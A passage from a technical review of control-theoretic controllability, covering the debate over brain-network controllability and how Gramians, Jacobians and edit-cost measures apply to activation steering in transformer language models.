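Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett (2019), in *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, granted that computing the eigenvalues is ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the calculation can cause large errors in the answer, but argued that theoretical controllability doesn't depend on that calculation. They relied on a proof about *structural controllability*, which depends on which nodes are connected but not on how strongly. If a pattern of connections is structurally controllable, almost every choice of weights passes Kalman's rank test. In the two-room example, every coupling passes except exactly zero. According to the reply, the proof in Menara, Gu and colleagues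 (2017), *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks*, covers these brain networks, whichever region receives the input.

The reply also criticized the count of 29 to 31 regions. A computer can't test whether an eigenvalue is exactly zero, so any such count depends on a cutoff, and a cutoff on the eigenvalue is in effect a limit on energy. The count is therefore the number of regions needed to control the network within a limit that Tu and colleagues chose, and a different limit would give a different number. The reply agreed that the energy required is so large that brain networks are "practically uncontrollable from one region", and denied that this had ever been in dispute.

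In *Brain Controllability* (2019), Suweis, Tu and colleagues replied that their claim was that the 2015 method couldn't show that one region can control the brain, and that they had never set out to prove that one region can't. They accepted that the structural method might be suitable, but wrote that it had been demonstrated for a specific region in a specific network, not for every region in all the original study's datasets. The two sides also disagreed over whether the worm connectome, in which about 7 percent of neurons need inputs, is a fair comparison.

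The reply has the better argument on the narrow theoretical question. Rounding errors don't affect a proof about the pattern of connections, and the failure of a numerical test isn't evidence that the true eigenvalue is zero. But both sides give this question more attention than it deserves, because the rank test doesn't account for the energy that control requires.

The most damaging point in the rejoinder is that the inputs are too large for the linear model. The model is at best an approximation to a nonlinear brain near its resting state. An input with an energy of 10²³ would take the brain far outside the range where the approximation holds, so the model can't be used to predict its effect. Gu and colleagues had defended linear models with a standard theorem that if the linear approximation is controllable, the nonlinear system is controllable within some neighborhood of the resting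 state. The theorem is correct, but the neighborhood may be extremely thin. If the approximation holds for inputs with an energy of up to 1, those inputs can move the brain in the most difficult direction by only about 5 × 10⁻¹², on a scale where the input has size 1.

### Comparing brains with random networks

A *null network* is a randomized version of a real network that keeps some of its properties, such as the number of connections, and scrambles the rest. If a result also appears in null networks, the scrambled properties can't be the reason for it. Tu and colleagues randomly rewired their brain networks and still found that hubs had high average controllability and weakly connected regions had high modal controllability. This happens because both scores depend heavily on sᵢ in any symmetric network, as the algebra above shows.

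Their test of the claim about brain systems was less convincing. They took the 30 regions with the highest scores and compared how these were distributed among systems in real and randomized networks. The two distributions correlated at 0.7, which they took as evidence that the systems have no specific roles in control. But the dataset had only 66 regions, so the top 30 were nearly half the brain. Even a large difference between systems might not have shown up.

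Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett compared 30 brain networks with 100 examples of each of several random designs, all with 128 nodes. When they plotted the scores, the brain networks clustered far from the random ones. Suweis and colleagues traced the disagreement to the connection weights. Tu and colleagues had rearranged the brain's own weights, whereas Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett had assigned every network new weights, drawn from a distribution estimated from brain data. To show that this choice matters, Suweis and colleagues simulated three random designs with 100 nodes each. The scores separated the designs when the weights came from one version of a skewed distribution, but not when they used another version of it and a different normalization.

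Tang, Giusti and colleagues (2017) did find differences between brains and null networks in a larger comparison, *Developmental increases in white matter network controllability support a growing diversity*. They studied 882 people aged 8 to 22 and averaged each score over all the regions of each person's brain.

| | Average controllability | Modal controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Real brains | 22.6 | 0.969 |
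| Shuffled, keeping each region's total connection strength | 19.5 | 0.958 |
| Shuffled, keeping each region's number of connections | 15.7 | 0.934 |

Tu and colleagues asked how a region's score relates to its connections, while Tang and colleagues asked how high the scores are overall, so their results don't contradict each other. But the gap in modal controllability may be weak evidence about control. Modal controllability averaged over regions is 1 − S/N, where S is the sum of the squared weights and N is the number of regions. Shuffling the weights doesn't change S, so if the null networks kept the brain's weights, the gap must come from the scaling that keeps each network stable. Brains would then differ from null networks in how much their matrices had to be scaled down. That's a real property of their wiring, but a much simpler one than being "optimized for high controllability",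 as Tang and colleagues describe them.

### Controlling a few patterns instead of every region

One way to avoid the numerical problems is to control less of the network's state. In *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks*, Ben Messaoud, Le Du and colleagues (2025) replaced control of the whole state with output controllability, using a small number of activity patterns as the outputs. They took the patterns from the network's *Laplacian*, a matrix with each node's total connection weight on the diagonal and the negatives of the connection weights elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are patterns of activity ordered from coarse to fine. In a coarse pattern, regions that are strongly connected to each other have similar values, while in a fine one, values can differ sharply between neighbors.

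If the rows of C are the chosen patterns, the Gramian for the outputs is CWC′, and its smallest eigenvalue determines the energy needed for the most difficult combination of patterns. The team computed this eigenvalue for 6,134 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 214 regions per brain and one region at a time as the input. With all 214 patterns, the computed smallest eigenvalues were negative, which must be numerical error because a true Gramian has no negative eigenvalues. With five patterns or fewer, they were positive for every region.

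Some improvement was guaranteed, because the patterns are at right angles to one another and removing one can never lower the smallest eigenvalue. The useful finding is that only about five of the 214 patterns had to remain. A positive value passes a test that the full calculation failed, though it may still be inaccurate.

In simulations of 100 artificial networks of 256 nodes, the team computed inputs to drive each network toward a random target state. They then measured *precision*, how well the chosen patterns matched the target, and *representativeness*, how well the whole state matched it. With fewer patterns, precision rose and representativeness fell by almost as much. The same trade-off appeared when the team used recordings from a stroke patient to model a shift from rest to imagined hand movement. A single input can bring a few broad patterns close to their targets, but the activity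 of individual regions may still differ considerably from the intended state.

Under the new scores, some regions in the visual and attention systems of the right hemisphere also looked more influential than they had under the standard measure. This change means little by itself, because the standard values were mostly numerical error. Better evidence for the new scores is that they matched known differences between the hemispheres that the standard measure had missed, such as the right side's dominance in spatial attention.

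### Linear models and real brains

All of these calculations assume that brain activity follows a linear rule. Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*. They used functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen, from 700 people and recordings from electrodes inside the skull from 122 people, all at rest. They fitted many linear and nonlinear models, including deep neural networks, to part of each person's data, then tested how well each model predicted the next measurement in the remaining data. Linear models that predict each value from earlier ones were the most accurate for both kinds of data. One nonlinear method came close on the MRI data, but only with settings that made it almost linear.

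One deep network explained more than 97 percent of the variance in the electrode recordings, but so did a simple baseline that predicted each value would equal the last one. Samples taken milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so even a poor model can score well. The baseline helped the researchers avoid mistaking the high score for evidence of a good model.

Individual neurons are strongly nonlinear, and the study offers an explanation for why brain recordings still look linear. Each measurement averages over many neurons and over time, and in simulations such averaging turned curved relationships into straight ones. Measurement noise and short recordings can hide any remaining curvature. A researcher can read each activation in a language model without averaging or noise, so linearity in brain recordings is not evidence of linearity in a transformer.

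The study also doesn't show that the 2015 brain model is correct. Nozari and colleagues estimated their matrices from recorded activity, while Gu and colleagues built theirs from streamline counts, so a linear rule may fit well even if the streamline matrix is wrong. The recordings included no outside inputs, so the study didn't test B. It judged the models by how well they predicted activity one step ahead. *Characterization of regional differences in resting-state fMRI with a data-driven network model* notes that it's unclear how the models would perform by other standards, and *Dynamic sensitivity analysis* points to work in which nonlinear models reproduced changes in connectivity over time that linear ones missed.

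Stimulating the brain tests the theory more directly. In *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans*, Khambhati, Kahn and colleagues (2019) stimulated the brains of 94 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for treatment. They passed current between neighboring electrodes in 45 combinations of strength, frequency and duration, averaging 1,655 trials per session, and recorded activity just before and after each pulse. They expected stimulating regions with high modal controllability to cause larger shifts in a state associated with forming memories. Stimulating areas with weak structural connections moved the brain toward states that are difficult to reach in the model, which is the direction the theory predicts.

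This is encouraging, but it doesn't test predicted energies, because the hypotheses concerned which sites would have larger effects, not how much current it would take to reach a particular state. Since modal controllability is nearly a restatement of weak connection, the result also fits the simpler idea that weakly connected sites respond differently to current. Suweis and colleagues had asked researchers to show that a controllability score explains something that connection strength alone doesn't. More generally, *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* reports limited success in using the theory to predict the outcomes of stimulation. Researchers have mostly used the scores to describe brain networks.

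### Checks for other large networks

Anyone who computes a Gramian for a large network, whether of brain regions or of a model's activations, can avoid most of these problems with a few checks. The easiest is to report the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For the brain networks of 2015 it was at least 4 × 10²², if the published average is taken at face value. Once the ratio passes about 10¹⁶, the smallest eigenvalue and any energy that depends on it are unreliable in double-precision arithmetic, and confirming them takes higher precision or a separate proof. The report should also give the number of steps, because Papallo and colleagues found that control energy in their brain model depended on the time allowed. They also found that control energy didn't distinguish 52 people with hearing loss from 30 with normal hearing, although controllability scores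 did.

Null networks need as much description as the real one, including where their weights came from and how they were scaled. It's also worth checking first whether a simple quantity, such as total connection strength, already predicts the score.

Choosing a few outputs in advance helps most when they are the ones the operator already wanted to control. With a single output, such as the log-odds that a language model will begin a refusal, there is no matrix to invert, and it does not matter that thousands of other directions may be almost impossible to reach.

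## The residual stream as a control system

The two-room example specified a state, a linear rule and an input, which was the heater. For a transformer, a researcher has to choose all three before computing a Gramian. One natural set of choices makes every state reachable, regardless of what the model has learned.

### From layers to matrices

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) use the last token's residual stream as the state, as do Nettasinghe and Joseph, because the model computes the next-token probabilities from that token's final vector. Both papers hold the other tokens' vectors fixed. This introduces no error within a single pass, because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so an edit to the last token can't change the vectors before it. The simplification matters from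 the next token on, because later tokens attend to the edited one.

The linear rule for layer k is its Jacobian Aₖ, computed at the state from an unedited run. Since a layer adds its output to the stream, Aₖ equals the identity matrix I plus the derivative of that output with respect to the stream. If a layer always added the same vector, Aₖ would be I and any push would pass through unchanged.

The remaining choice is where edits enter and in which directions. The columns of Bₖ are the effects of the permitted pushes at layer k, and uₖ lists their strengths. Skifstad and colleagues may add any vector after each layer, so Bₖ = I. Nettasinghe and Joseph allow one direction vₖ per layer and add it before the layer, which then transforms it, so Bₖ = Aₖvₖ. If δₖ is the difference between the edited and the unedited state on arrival at layer k, then for small pushes

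δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖδₖ + Bₖuₖ

The unedited run plays the part that rest played for the rooms: with no input, δ stays at zero.

### The layered Gramian

A push that enters at layer k passes through every later layer on its way to the final state. Let Φₖ be the product of the Jacobians of all the layers after k, with the latest on the left. For the last layer there is nothing left to pass through, so Φ is I. The difference d between the edited and unedited final states is the sum of ΦₖBₖuₖ over the layers, and the Gramian is

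W = the sum of ΦₖBₖBₖ′Φₖ′ over all layers k

If every layer had the same Jacobian A, Φₖ would be a power of A, and the Gramian W would have the same form as in the two-room example. The minimum energy is again d′W⁻¹d.

*Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) gives the matching rank test for neural ODEs, networks whose depth is continuous instead of divided into layers. It treats full rank as a first-order indicator of what is reachable near one run, not as a guarantee for the nonlinear network. The same caution applies to transformers in general, though one important case needs no linear approximation.

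### Full control with unrestricted edits

Suppose an editor can add any vector after every layer. The editor can then produce any chosen final state by adding the difference between that state and the actual one after the last layer. This works exactly, however nonlinear the layers are, and the edit's energy is the squared length of that difference.

The Gramian gives the same answer. With Bₖ = I, the last layer contributes I × I = I to the sum, and the other terms have no negative eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue of W is therefore at least 1, every eigenvalue of W⁻¹ is at most 1, and

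E = d′W⁻¹d ≤ |d|²

So every final state is reachable, with an energy no greater than its squared distance from the unedited state. For example, an editor could paste in the final vector from a different prompt and get that prompt's next-token probabilities. This is as true of a transformer with random weights as of a trained one.

Using the earlier layers as well can lower the energy but never raise it. In a network of 32 layers that all pass pushes on unchanged, W is 32I. The editor can cover one thirty-second of the distance after each layer, at a total energy of |d|²/32. Energy is the sum of the squared sizes of the pushes, so many small pushes take less energy than one large push over the same distance.

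Skifstad and colleagues want to design a good controller rather than determine what is reachable, so trivial reachability is not a problem for them. Their method, a *linear quadratic regulator*, chooses edits that minimize a weighted sum of the squared size of the edits and the squared deviation of a feature's strength from its target at each layer. Reachability is informative about what can be controlled only when the problem limits the layers, the directions, the size of the edits or the output.

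### What each restriction does

To see the effect of these limits, suppose the stream holds two numbers and the network has three layers, with edits after each layer. Near the unedited run, the second layer adds a push's first number to its second number, and the third layer adds half the first number to the second. Pushes otherwise pass through unchanged. A push of (1, 0) therefore ends up as (1, 1.5) if made after the first layer, (1, 0.5) if made after the second, and (1, 0) if made after the third.

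| Permitted edits | Rows of W | Energy to shift the final state by (1, 0) | By (0, 1) | Energy to raise the second number by 1, whatever happens to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vector, after every layer | (3, 2), (2, 5.5) | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Any vector, after the first layer only | (1, 1.5), (1.5, 3.25) | 3.25 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Multiples of (1, 0), after every layer | (3, 2), (2, 2.5) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
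| Multiples of (0, 1), after every layer | (0, 0), (0, 3) | Unreachable | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Multiples of (1, 0), after the first layer only | (1, 1.5), (1.5, 2.25) | Unreachable | Unreachable | 0.44 |

Intervening at fewer layers removes terms from the sum. If the remaining Φₖ is invertible, every state is still reachable in the linear model, but the guarantee on energy no longer holds. Shifting the state by (1, 0) from the first layer takes an energy of 3.25, because the push has to be (1, −1.5) to cancel what the later layers will add to the second number.

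Limiting the directions lowers the rank, because each layer adds at most one dimension per permitted direction. With one direction per layer, edits to Llama 2 could reach at most 32 of the 4,096 dimensions in the linear model. Which direction is permitted also matters. Pushes along (1, 0) at all three layers reach every state, because the layers spread them into the second number by different amounts, but pushes along (0, 1) never affect the first number.

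An ordinary steering vector limits both, as in the last row of the table. The reachable final states all lie on a line, and neither target state is on it. But a push of two thirds raises the second number by 1. If that number were the model's tendency to refuse, the editor could set refusal to any value while having almost no control over the state as a whole.

Limiting the size of the intervention does not change W, but it restricts the reachable states to an ellipse. With a limit of 0.3 and no restriction on direction, the ellipse contains the target (0, 1) but not (1, 0).

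When the output is a single number, the Gramian reduces to a single number too. Nettasinghe and Joseph compute a *gain* for each layer, which is the change in a final concept score per unit of push at that layer. If h is the list of gains, the Gramian is |h|², the minimum energy for a change Δy is Δy²/|h|², and the lowest-energy plan pushes each layer in proportion to its gain. In the third row of the table, the gains on the second number are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. To change that number by 1, the lowest-energy pushes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which use an energy of 0.40, while equal pushes of 0.5 use 0.75.

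Nettasinghe and Joseph tried such plans on the full GPT-2-large, and in every dataset the plans took the least energy or tied for the least. Equal pushes at all layers often took two to five times as much, and pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much. The comparison with equal pushes is more informative because energy is a sum of squares. Even if all 36 layers of GPT-2-large had the same gain, pushing at only one would take 36 times the energy of spreading the push evenly.

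### Post-training and control energy

Garg (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Account of Cognitive Effort in Language Models*, used layered Gramians to study *post-training*, the process that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Garg compared a base model with the versions produced by three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be checked. At each stage, Garg fitted linear maps from layer to layer and computed the minimum energy needed to move the state from one end of the network to the other.

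The energy rose at every stage. Fewer of the Gramian's eigenvalues were large, so fewer directions were easy to move in. Both the easy and the hard directions rotated away from those of the base model. Garg concludes that steering remains possible after post-training but takes more energy unless the edits follow the new easy directions.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training changes how controllable a language model's states are, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. Garg's abstract doesn't name the models, give the energies or state which edits the Gramians permit. The table shows that the permitted edits matter a great deal. The energy d′W⁻¹d can also rise because the start and end states lie farther apart, even if W hasn't changed.

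A particular behavior can become easier to produce even when the average energy needed to reach a state rises. Suppose training changes a Gramian's eigenvalues from 2 and 2 to 3 and 0.5. The average energy for a state of length 1 rises from 0.5 to 1.17, and the number of easy directions falls from two to one. But if the behavior depends only on the first direction, the energy needed to control it falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

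*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which a model's representations are spread. It did so through the same three kinds of training in Tülu 3.1, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank fell steadily during reinforcement learning, unlike in the two earlier stages. If Garg's models behaved similarly, a narrowing of the representations can't fully explain a rise in energy at every stage.

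Garg also found that conversational prompts took more control energy than math prompts, though most people would call math harder. This casts doubt on the term "cognitive effort" in the paper's title, since there's no obvious reason for control energy to track how hard a problem is.

### Depth, tokens or no time at all

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, leaves time out of the model. The state consists of all the hidden activations in a simple feedforward network, and the control is the network's ordinary input rather than an edit. B contains the slope of each activation with respect to each input. Moon sets A = 0, which reduces the Gramian to W = BB′.

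Moon's first example has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, the slopes in B are (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073). The diagonal of W contains the squares of these slopes, which rank the first neuron as the most controllable, at 0.548, and the last as the least, at 0.005. But B has only one column, so W has rank 1. Near this input, the four activations move in fixed proportions, and no input can change one of them alone. The diagonal measures how sensitive each neuron is to the input, which is a weaker property than being able to set it independently of the others.

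Other quantities in the analysis also measure less than their names suggest. The only nonzero Hankel singular value, 0.288, is just the slope of the output with respect to the input. Moon's importance score for each neuron is proportional to its squared slope in B, so the ranking in this example does not reflect how the neurons affect the output. Setting A to 0 removes the connection between the layers, so the first-layer neurons get an observability of zero even though they affect the output through the second layer. A layered Gramian keeps that connection in Φₖ.

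The second example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and two outputs, shows that how controllable a network is depends on the input it is processing. Moon kept the weights the same and moved the input from (0.3, −0.2) to (−2, −2), where the activation function is nearly flat for many neurons. The largest Hankel singular value fell from 0.198 to 0.060, and the diagonal entries of W fell by factors of four to six. Moon leaves language models to future work.

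Mamba, a language model design without attention, keeps a hidden state in each layer and updates it at every token by hₖ = Aₖhₖ₋₁ + Bₖxₖ, where the time step k now counts tokens and xₖ comes from the current token. The layer reads its output from the state as Cₖhₖ. The matrices vary with the token, but fixing them at their values for a given text makes each layer's recurrence a time-varying linear system, with no Jacobians to estimate.

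Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, define the Gramian for such systems, but they measure an *Influence Score* in three Mamba models. A token's score in a layer is the sum of the sizes of its effects on the layer's outputs at its own position and all later ones. In the model with 130 million parameters, the average score in the last third of the layers was 11.4 times the average in the first third. In the two models with 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios were 6.7 and 6.3.

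This score can't be used to determine which states are reachable. It includes no target state or control energy, and the algorithm takes absolute values throughout, so effects of opposite sign add up when they should cancel. Each layer's score also measures effects only on that layer's own output, so a high score in a late layer doesn't mean a larger effect on the text. The study's abstract reports a strong bias toward recent tokens, but earlier tokens scored higher in the experiment on position, with late-to-early ratios of 0.75 to 0.97. Some of that advantage arises because the score sums effects over later outputs, and early tokens have more of them.

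Researchers can treat tokens as time steps in a transformer too. Tomaz, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025) tracked how hidden states change from token to token in 20 open models and derived a minimal push that favors a chosen next token. A full Gramian would be much harder to build over tokens than over layers. A transformer carries forward information about every earlier token at every layer, so its state grows with the text. The choice of each token is also discontinuous, so a small push either changes the chosen token or has no effect on it. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating this choice as a random disturbance to the system.

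A third option combines the two axes. Video generators run all their layers at each step of refining a video, and *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats each layer at each step as one point on a single timeline. For a transformer, a timeline over depth alone is enough when an intervention should change only the next token, but not when it should change the tone of a whole answer.

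### Which prompt supplies the Jacobians

Each Jacobian belongs to one run, so a Gramian computed from it describes one prompt. To describe a whole class of prompts, researchers have to average, and the result depends on whether they do so before or after computing the gains. Suppose two successive layers both have a slope of 2 on one prompt and 0 on another. The gains through both layers are 4 and 0, which average to 2. Averaging the slopes first gives each layer a slope of 1, so the gain is 1. Nettasinghe and Joseph therefore compute the gains prompt by prompt and then average them.

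Skifstad and colleagues average earlier in the process. They take the mean state at each layer over a set of prompts, compute the Jacobians there once and reuse them for new text. This saves a great deal of computation, but feeding the mean state at one layer into the model generally won't produce the mean state at the next, and their error bound includes a term for this gap. The reuse also depends on Jacobians being similar across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity score for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 out of 1 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where steering vectors often work best.

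### How to measure the size of an edit

So far, energy has meant squared length in the coordinates of the residual stream. This measure is questionable even for comparing layers of the same model. In the two-billion-parameter model described earlier, the activations grew so much within two layers that a push of a tenth of the stream's length would count as 6.3 times as much energy at the later layer. Dividing each push by the length of the stream at its layer, as Raj does, removes that difference.

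It doesn't remove the dependence on coordinates, which already affected the ranking of directions for the rooms. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, notes that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer's activations and compensate for it in the later computation without changing the model's predictions. Measuring edits in the new coordinates also changes their energies.

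Picozzi and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure an edit by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities. The standard measure of such a change is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a small edit δ,

KL ≈ ½ δ′Gδ, with G = J′HJ

J is the Jacobian from the edited layer to the final state. H describes how sensitive the probabilities are to the final state. If only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small change s in the gap between their logits gives a KL divergence of about ½p(1 − p)s². The same change gives about 25 times as much KL divergence when the two tokens are equally likely as when one has a probability of 99 percent.

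The approximation is accurate for small edits. Across 99 measurements in 11 models, Picozzi found ratios of actual to predicted KL between 0.948 and 1.224, with a median of 1.000. Edits of equal length can have very different effects. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found a condition number of around 10⁷ for G, so an edit in the most sensitive direction would change the predictions about ten million times as much as an equally long edit in the least sensitive one.

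Edits that minimize this cost cause fewer side effects than edits that minimize length. Wang and colleagues steered models toward grammatical changes, such as from "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated words shifted. Ignoring G in an otherwise identical procedure increased this shift by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, and by 1.8 and 2.5 at the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. At the deepest layer they tested in each of the larger models, G was less uneven and the difference in side effects was no longer significant.

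Picozzi reports much larger factors, about 11 to 127, for other targets in smaller models. Those factors aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they include every change in the predictions, even the intended change, added up over a series of small steps.

The change in the output is a poor measure of effort in a layered Gramian. Suppose an editor may add any vector after every layer, and G measures the effort at that layer. The Gramian's terms become ΦₖGₖ⁻¹Φₖ′, and since J is the same matrix as Φₖ here, Gₖ = Φₖ′HΦₖ. If these matrices are invertible, the Jacobians cancel and every layer contributes the same term, H⁻¹. Reaching a given final state then takes the same measured effort from any layer, because G measures the change in the output rather than the size of the push. An editor who wants to limit side effects should use this measure. To find which layer needs the smallest push,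 it's better to measure the push where it enters, as a fraction of the stream's length.

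## How closely a linear model predicts a transformer

The Gramians and energies in the last section come from a linear model built out of Jacobians, while the transformer itself is nonlinear. Researchers who defend the approximation often cite evidence of "linearity" in language models, but the word covers three separate claims:

- *Straight concepts*: a concept such as toxicity corresponds to one direction in the residual stream, and moving along it changes the concept steadily.
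- *Local linearity*: the Jacobians from one run predict what small pushes will do to that run.
- *Shared Jacobians*: the Jacobians stay similar from one prompt to another.

Each claim can hold without the others. Suppose a layer squares its input. At an input of 3, the slope, which is the layer's Jacobian, is 6, so adding 0.1 to the input should raise the output by about 0.6. It raises it by 0.61. At −3 the slope is −6, and adding 0.1 lowers the output by 0.59. The layer is locally linear in both places, but the Jacobians have opposite signs. A perfectly linear layer has the same Jacobian everywhere, but the states passing through it may represent a concept along a curve.

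Control methods rely on different assumptions. A Gramian for one prompt requires only local linearity. A fixed steering vector uses no Jacobian, but the concept must be represented along a straight line, and the vector works on many prompts only if the readout's slope along it has the same sign on all of them. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which converts changes to a model's weights into steering vectors, relies on Jacobians being similar across inputs. The exact vector depends on the input, so the method fits one matrix to the Jacobians of many inputs by least squares, which gives their average. If a slope is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, the average is 0, which is wrong for all of them.

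The linear quadratic regulator of Skifstad and colleagues relies on all three claims, because it sets a target along a concept direction, uses Jacobians to plan the edits, and reuses that plan on new text.

### Predicting small pushes

A linear model can reproduce a run almost perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of an edit. Golden (*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, 2025) computed matrices that turn a prompt's input vectors into the model's final vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. Golden did this by freezing the nonlinear parts of the computation, such as the attention weights and the scaling factor in normalization, at their values for that prompt.

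Golden says that the frozen matrices hold only at the exact input. The function Swish, which many models use in their feed-forward layers, shows why. Swish multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 1 the factor is 0.731, so the output is 0.731, and a model with the factor frozen reproduces it exactly. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The frozen model predicts a rise of 0.073 because it ignores the change in the factor, while using the slope of Swish at x = 1 gives 0.093.

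Control therefore needs ordinary Jacobians, and Nettasinghe and Joseph tested them most directly. They tried to predict how much changing the activations at each layer of GPT-2 shifts a concept score, which is the component of the final state along the concept's direction. They did this on ten classification tasks, including sentiment, irony and toxicity.

The state of GPT-2-large has 1,280 numbers, but the researchers' simplified model, or *surrogate*, kept only 32 directions per layer. One was the concept direction, and they chose the other 31 by using the Jacobians to trace where pushes along the concept directions spread. Choosing those 31 at random gave worse predictions.

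Nettasinghe and Joseph computed the gains from one set of prompts. They measured the gains in the full model on another set by adding and subtracting a vector of length 0.1 at each layer.

| Model | Mean rank correlation of predicted and measured gains | Mean ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The result for GPT-2-large is impressive because the best layer varied by task. On some tasks the gain rose almost steadily toward the last layer, and on others it had a broad plateau or rose and fell several times. The surrogate also produced the plans described earlier, which saved energy in the full model.

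However, correlations don't show whether the predicted gains are the right size, since a surrogate that doubled every gain would still have a correlation of 1. The energy test doesn't show this either, because the researchers took only the relative strengths of the pushes from the surrogate, then searched in the full model for the overall strength that reached the target.

They also measure gains by taking half the difference between the effects of a positive and a negative push, which hides some curvature. If a push of size u changes the score by u + 5u², a push of 0.1 raises it by 0.15 and a push of −0.1 lowers it by 0.05. Half the difference is 0.1, which is what a straight line with slope 1 predicts, even though the positive push actually raises the score by 50 percent more.

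Picozzi's measurements, described earlier, give better evidence on size. In them, a formula based on Jacobians closely predicted the actual effect of small edits on the next-token probabilities.

The pushes in the GPT-2 experiment were also very small. Agreement stayed high for pushes of length 0.01 to 0.5, but even a push of 0.5 would turn a stream of length 75, like the one at layer 22 of the two-billion-parameter model described earlier, by only 0.4 degrees. Nettasinghe and Joseph call their surrogate "deliberately local" and recommend checking every plan in the full model.

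They also propose that larger models are easier to describe with a small linear model. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models from 2019, the largest with under a billion parameters. Most of the improvement came between the medium and large models, and it varied by task.

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, found a related pattern in more than 30 models, most of them larger than these. They computed each layer's Jacobian without the part that passes the stream through unchanged, and compared the directions the Jacobians amplify most. These directions tended to line up across layers and tokens in trained models but not in untrained ones. The alignment grew during training and was stronger in models with better benchmark scores. If successive layers amplify the same few directions, a few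 directions can capture most of what happens to a push, which may be why 32 were enough for GPT-2-large.

Aubry and colleagues also report that a token's path through the layers becomes straighter with training. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly straight path, trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. Straightness describes the path of unedited states, while local linearity describes how states respond to an edit.

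### How large an edit can be

Normalization alone limits how large an edit can be before a linear model fails. Suppose an edit adds a vector at right angles to the residual stream, and normalization then rescales the result to length 1. If the added vector is a tenth as long as the stream, the linear model overestimates the component in the added direction by only half a percent. If it is half as long, the model predicts a component of 0.5, but the actual value is 0.447, so the prediction is 12 percent too high. If it is as long as the stream, the prediction is 41 percent too high. The error keeps growing with larger edits because the linear prediction grows without limit, while the actual component can never exceed 1.

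*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives the general rule that the terms left out of steering formulas of this type grow with the square of the edit's size. Halving an edit cuts the error to about a quarter and the effect to about half, so the error relative to the effect also falls by about half.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured such errors for 46 layer Jacobians, using multiples of a reference vector as pushes. The error was consistently around 5 percent for pushes less than a tenth as long as that vector. But each Jacobian described only one layer, and errors can grow or cancel in later layers, so the result doesn't imply that predictions for a whole network are within 5 percent.

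Researchers can find the limits of the linear range without computing a Jacobian. If one edit raises a score by 0.2 and another by 0.3, a linear model predicts a combined rise of 0.5. A rise of only 0.35 would mean that at least one edit is too large or that the two interact. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, use such failures to mark where the linear range ends. In GPT-2-style models, they found a limited range in which the linear description worked, and slopes computed in advance predicted the effects of edits at different layers and tokens.

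A Jacobian can remain useful over a longer path if the editor moves in small steps. Wang and colleagues' steering procedure takes 30 steps but computes the Jacobian only once, at the start. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as much compute and gave less accurate results, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of updating it. They did update H, the matrix for how sensitive the probabilities are to the final state, so their result doesn't support treating the whole computation from edit to probabilities as linear.

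Behavior can also respond nonlinearly to steering. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted curves of behavior against steering strength and found that the effect wasn't proportional to strength. A slope measured at one strength may therefore be wrong at another, and it becomes uninformative when the behavior is near its ceiling. If a model already gives the target answer with probability 0.95, no edit can raise that probability by more than 0.05.

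Saturation of this kind makes a linear model overestimate an effect, but a linear model can also miss an effect entirely. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) simulates a small system with four state variables, based on a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. One route through the system has a gate that opens only when activity passes a threshold. The route looks nearly closed in the Jacobian because a tiny push doesn't open the gate, though larger pushes do. The strength of the route peaked at an input of about 1.05 and was a quarter lower at an input of 2. A Gramian based on that Jacobian would have made the route look almost unusable. The simulation was built to have a threshold, so it can't show how common such routes are in language models, but it does show that a system can have usable routes that look unreachable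 in its linear model.

### Reusing Jacobians on new prompts

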